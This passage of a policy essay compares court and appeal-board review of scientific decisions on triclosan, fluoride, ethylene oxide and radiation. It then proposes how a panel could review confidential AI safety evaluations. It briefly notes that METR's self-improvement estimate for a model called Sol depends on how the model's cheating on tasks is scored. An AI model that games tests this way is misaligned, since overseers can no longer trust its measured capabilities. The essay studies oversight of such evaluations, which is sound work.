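A dispute over triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient, clarified how closely the board must review ECHA's decisions. ECHA had ordered the manufacturer, BASF Grenzach, to do more tests, partly to learn whether triclosan persists in the environment and whether it harms the developing nervous system. In 2016 the board upheld most of these demands because the company had not shown that existing data settled the questions. BASF argued that the board should have examined the whole matter afresh. The General Court rejected this argument in 2019, ruling that the board only has to decide whether the company's arguments reveal an error. The error need not be manifest, because the board has members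 with scientific qualifications.

Downs might have done better before such a board. A technically qualified member could have asked whether officials could learn enough about a garden one metre away from a trial at eight metres, without having to find the government's answer plainly wrong. But she would first have needed the right to appeal, and the approval of a pesticide for the whole country is not of individual concern to one neighbour.

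### A fresh decision: fluoride in drinking water

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, anyone can petition the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate a chemical the act covers. If the agency refuses, the petitioner can sue, and a federal judge decides the matter *de novo*, without deferring to the refusal. The petitioner must show that the chemical more likely than not presents an unreasonable risk.

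In November 2016 the campaign group Food & Water Watch and others asked the EPA to ban the addition of fluoride to drinking water, arguing that it harms children's developing brains. The EPA refused, and the case went to Judge Edward Chen. He heard expert witnesses in 2020, then paused the case to await new research, including a review by the government's National Toxicology Program. He held a second trial in early 2024, when the review was still a draft.

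Chen ruled for the petitioners that September. One of his calculations began with 4 milligrams of fluoride per litre as a hazardous level. The EPA's usual practice is to want exposure at least ten times lower than the hazardous level, because some people are more sensitive than others:

4 / 10 = 0.4 milligrams per litre

American water suppliers that add fluoride aim for 0.7 milligrams per liter, nearly double the 0.4 that a tenfold safety margin would allow. The lowest level at which researchers had observed harm was 4 milligrams per liter, so the actual margin is about 5.7. Judge Chen thought a hundredfold margin, which would put the limit at 0.04, was arguably more appropriate because researchers had observed harm at 4 milligrams per liter, rather than finding that level harmless.

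He also considered a pooled analysis that linked each 0.28 milligrams of fluoride per litre of a pregnant woman's urine to a loss of one IQ point in her child. The median concentration for pregnant American women was about 0.8 milligrams per litre.

The final version of the toxicology review, published a month before the ruling, concluded with moderate confidence that fluoride levels above 1.5 milligrams per litre are associated with lower IQ, but it had too little data to determine whether 0.7 is harmful. Chen used the safety margin to assess the risk at 0.7. A critic could fairly object that the margin is a policy choice, not evidence of harm at that level. Chen answered that Congress had asked about unreasonable risk and that he was using the EPA's own method for judging it. He wrote that he was not finding with certainty that fluoridated water injures people, and he left the EPA to choose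 how to respond.

The standard of review probably decided this case. If Chen had looked only for a manifest error, the EPA could have pointed to the uncertainty at low doses, as the British government did over pesticides, and would probably have won. Because he had to decide the question himself, uncertainty didn't automatically favour the agency.

The EPA appealed in January 2025. In its brief that July, it mostly challenged the procedure rather than Judge Chen's findings on toxicology. It argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing and that Chen should have kept to the evidence in the original petition instead of waiting for new research. A higher court could overturn the judgment on either ground without deciding whether he was right about fluoride.

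### American courts after *Loper Bright*

In most American challenges to a scientific decision, unlike in the fluoride trial, judges overturn the decision only if it is "arbitrary and capricious". The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* describes this standard. An agency can fail it by ignoring an important part of the problem, giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or failing to connect the facts to its choice. Judges defer most on statistics and scientific models, and they reject a model only if it has no rational relationship to the data.

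In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, but they still defer to agencies on scientific facts. If Congress passed a law on "dangerous" AI models, a judge would decide what "dangerous" means, but would probably accept an agency's reasonable finding that a particular model can write a working cyberattack.

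That August, a federal appeals court in Washington still deferred to the EPA on a scientific finding. The chemical company Huntsman had challenged the agency's estimate of the cancer risk from ethylene oxide, an industrial gas, and preferred a much lower estimate by a Texas regulator.

The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program warns in a paper that agencies now have more to gain from presenting a legal or political choice as a scientific finding. It gives the example of the EPA's 2025 proposal to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. The proposal mixed scientific arguments with policy arguments and new readings of the law. The paper suggests that judges should separate these reasons and defer only to the scientific ones.

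### Changing the assessor or the assumption

A government that dislikes a scientific finding can change the assumption behind it or give the scientific work to someone else, without having to refute the finding in court.

President Trump's order of May 2025 to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concerns an assumption, the proportional model, under which no dose of radiation is completely safe. A common estimate is a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, a unit of radiation dose. The commission's limit for a member of the public is a thousandth of a sievert a year from a licensed plant. For one year at the limit, the proportional model gives:

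5% × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

That is 50 deaths among a million people. If doses below a tenth of a sievert do no harm, the expected number is zero. No study could reliably detect 50 extra deaths among the many thousands who will die of cancer anyway, so it is hard to tell from the evidence which model is right.

Some radiation scientists have long thought that the proportional model exaggerates the danger of small doses, so reviewing it is reasonable. But the president had already called the model unsound in the order that told the commission to reconsider it. If the commission adopted a threshold, opponents of new reactors would have to argue every later licensing case on that basis. They could challenge the new rule itself in court, but judges would defer to the commission on the science.

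A 2026 memo moved the EPA's chemical assessments from the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) programme to the agency's policy offices. IRIS had produced the ethylene oxide estimate that Huntsman failed to overturn. The memo therefore weakened the standing of findings that companies had been unable to defeat in court.

A government may have good reasons to replace an assessor. Some IRIS reviews, for example, took many years. But scientists in a policy office work for the people who have to write the rule and defend its cost. The Red Book raised concerns about this arrangement in 1983.

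Deference makes such changes more powerful, because judges who deferred to the old assessor may also defer to the new one. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program proposes that judges first ask whether the agency still has the relevant experts, whether it consulted them, whether it had scientific reasons for departing from their advice and whether it documented its work. The EPA said in July 2025 that it was losing more than 3,700 staff, almost 23% of its January workforce, and it closed its research office. A judge can ask these questions without redoing the science, but may still find it awkward to decide whether an agency has become too weak to deserve deference, especially when an elected president weakened it deliberately.

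### A standard for secret tests of short-lived models

None of the four chemical disputes moved at a speed that would suit AI.

| Standard | Dispute | What the challenger had to show | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Pesticide spray | A manifest error | 4 years 10 months, from claim to appeal ruling |
| Review of reasoning | Titanium dioxide | A relevant factor that the experts left out | 5 years 5 months, from the regulation's publication to the appeal ruling |
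| Specialist review | Triclosan | An error, which need not be manifest | About 2 years before the board |
| Fresh decision | Fluoride | An unreasonable risk, more likely than not | 7 years 10 months, from petition to trial ruling |

Any of these procedures would have produced a ruling on GPT-5.6 Sol long after its successor was in use.

A fresh decision would give a challenger the best chance of correcting a bad evaluation, but it would require the most evidence. Both sides' experts would need the test files and probably the model without its safeguards, and each extra person with access makes a leak more likely. Strong deference would require much less evidence, but secrecy would make it almost useless to a challenger, because an outsider who can't read an AI developer's tests has little hope of finding a manifest error in them. Downs, by contrast, could read the pesticides committee's papers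 and find the eight-metre assumption.

Reviewing the reasoning is a better fit for AI safety evaluations. The reviewer would need a confidential copy of the evaluation, including its assumptions and the results that contradicted its conclusion. In Sol's case, the reviewer could check whether OpenAI had considered how much METR's estimate depends on the scoring of cheating before it rated Sol below High for self-improvement. She wouldn't have to decide whether the 11-hour or 270-hour figure was right. The density question is similar, because there too the choice of how to process the same data can change the answer several-fold.

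The weakness of this standard is that a company with careful writers can mention every relevant factor and still reach a bad conclusion. Lawyers alone might not notice that a test was too easy or that the testers gave up too soon. A panel modeled on ECHA's board, with at least one member who has run AI evaluations, would be more likely to notice. Finding such members would be hard because many people with that experience have worked for the developers or hope to.

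An appeal to ECHA's board suspends the agency's demand, and the chemical stays on sale. Copying this rule for AI would be dangerous, because a developer could suspend an order to restrict a model merely by appealing, and a two-year appeal might outlast the model. Automatically suspending a release whenever somebody objects would be just as bad, since competitors could block each other's products. The panel could instead decide within days whether a restriction should apply while it considers the case.

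An appeal board could also concentrate on methods that developers reuse. A ruling that a developer must report its results under more than one scoring rule, or explain why one is enough, would apply to the next model as well. The AI Act gives the EU's AI Office no such board, so a developer that disputes one of its decisions goes to the EU courts. Krajewski predicted in 2023 that the difficulty of reviewing complex science would recur in AI regulation. He doubts that judges can realistically examine such decisions much more closely, and would rather make the original decisions more open.

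How much a reviewer should defer also depends on who made the judgement. American courts defer to agencies partly because agencies employ experts and partly because they often decide through a process the public can take part in. OpenAI employs experts too, but it has no such process for its safety ratings, and it earns money from the models it approves. The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't sell the models it tests, so a reviewer would have better reason to defer to its findings than to OpenAI's.
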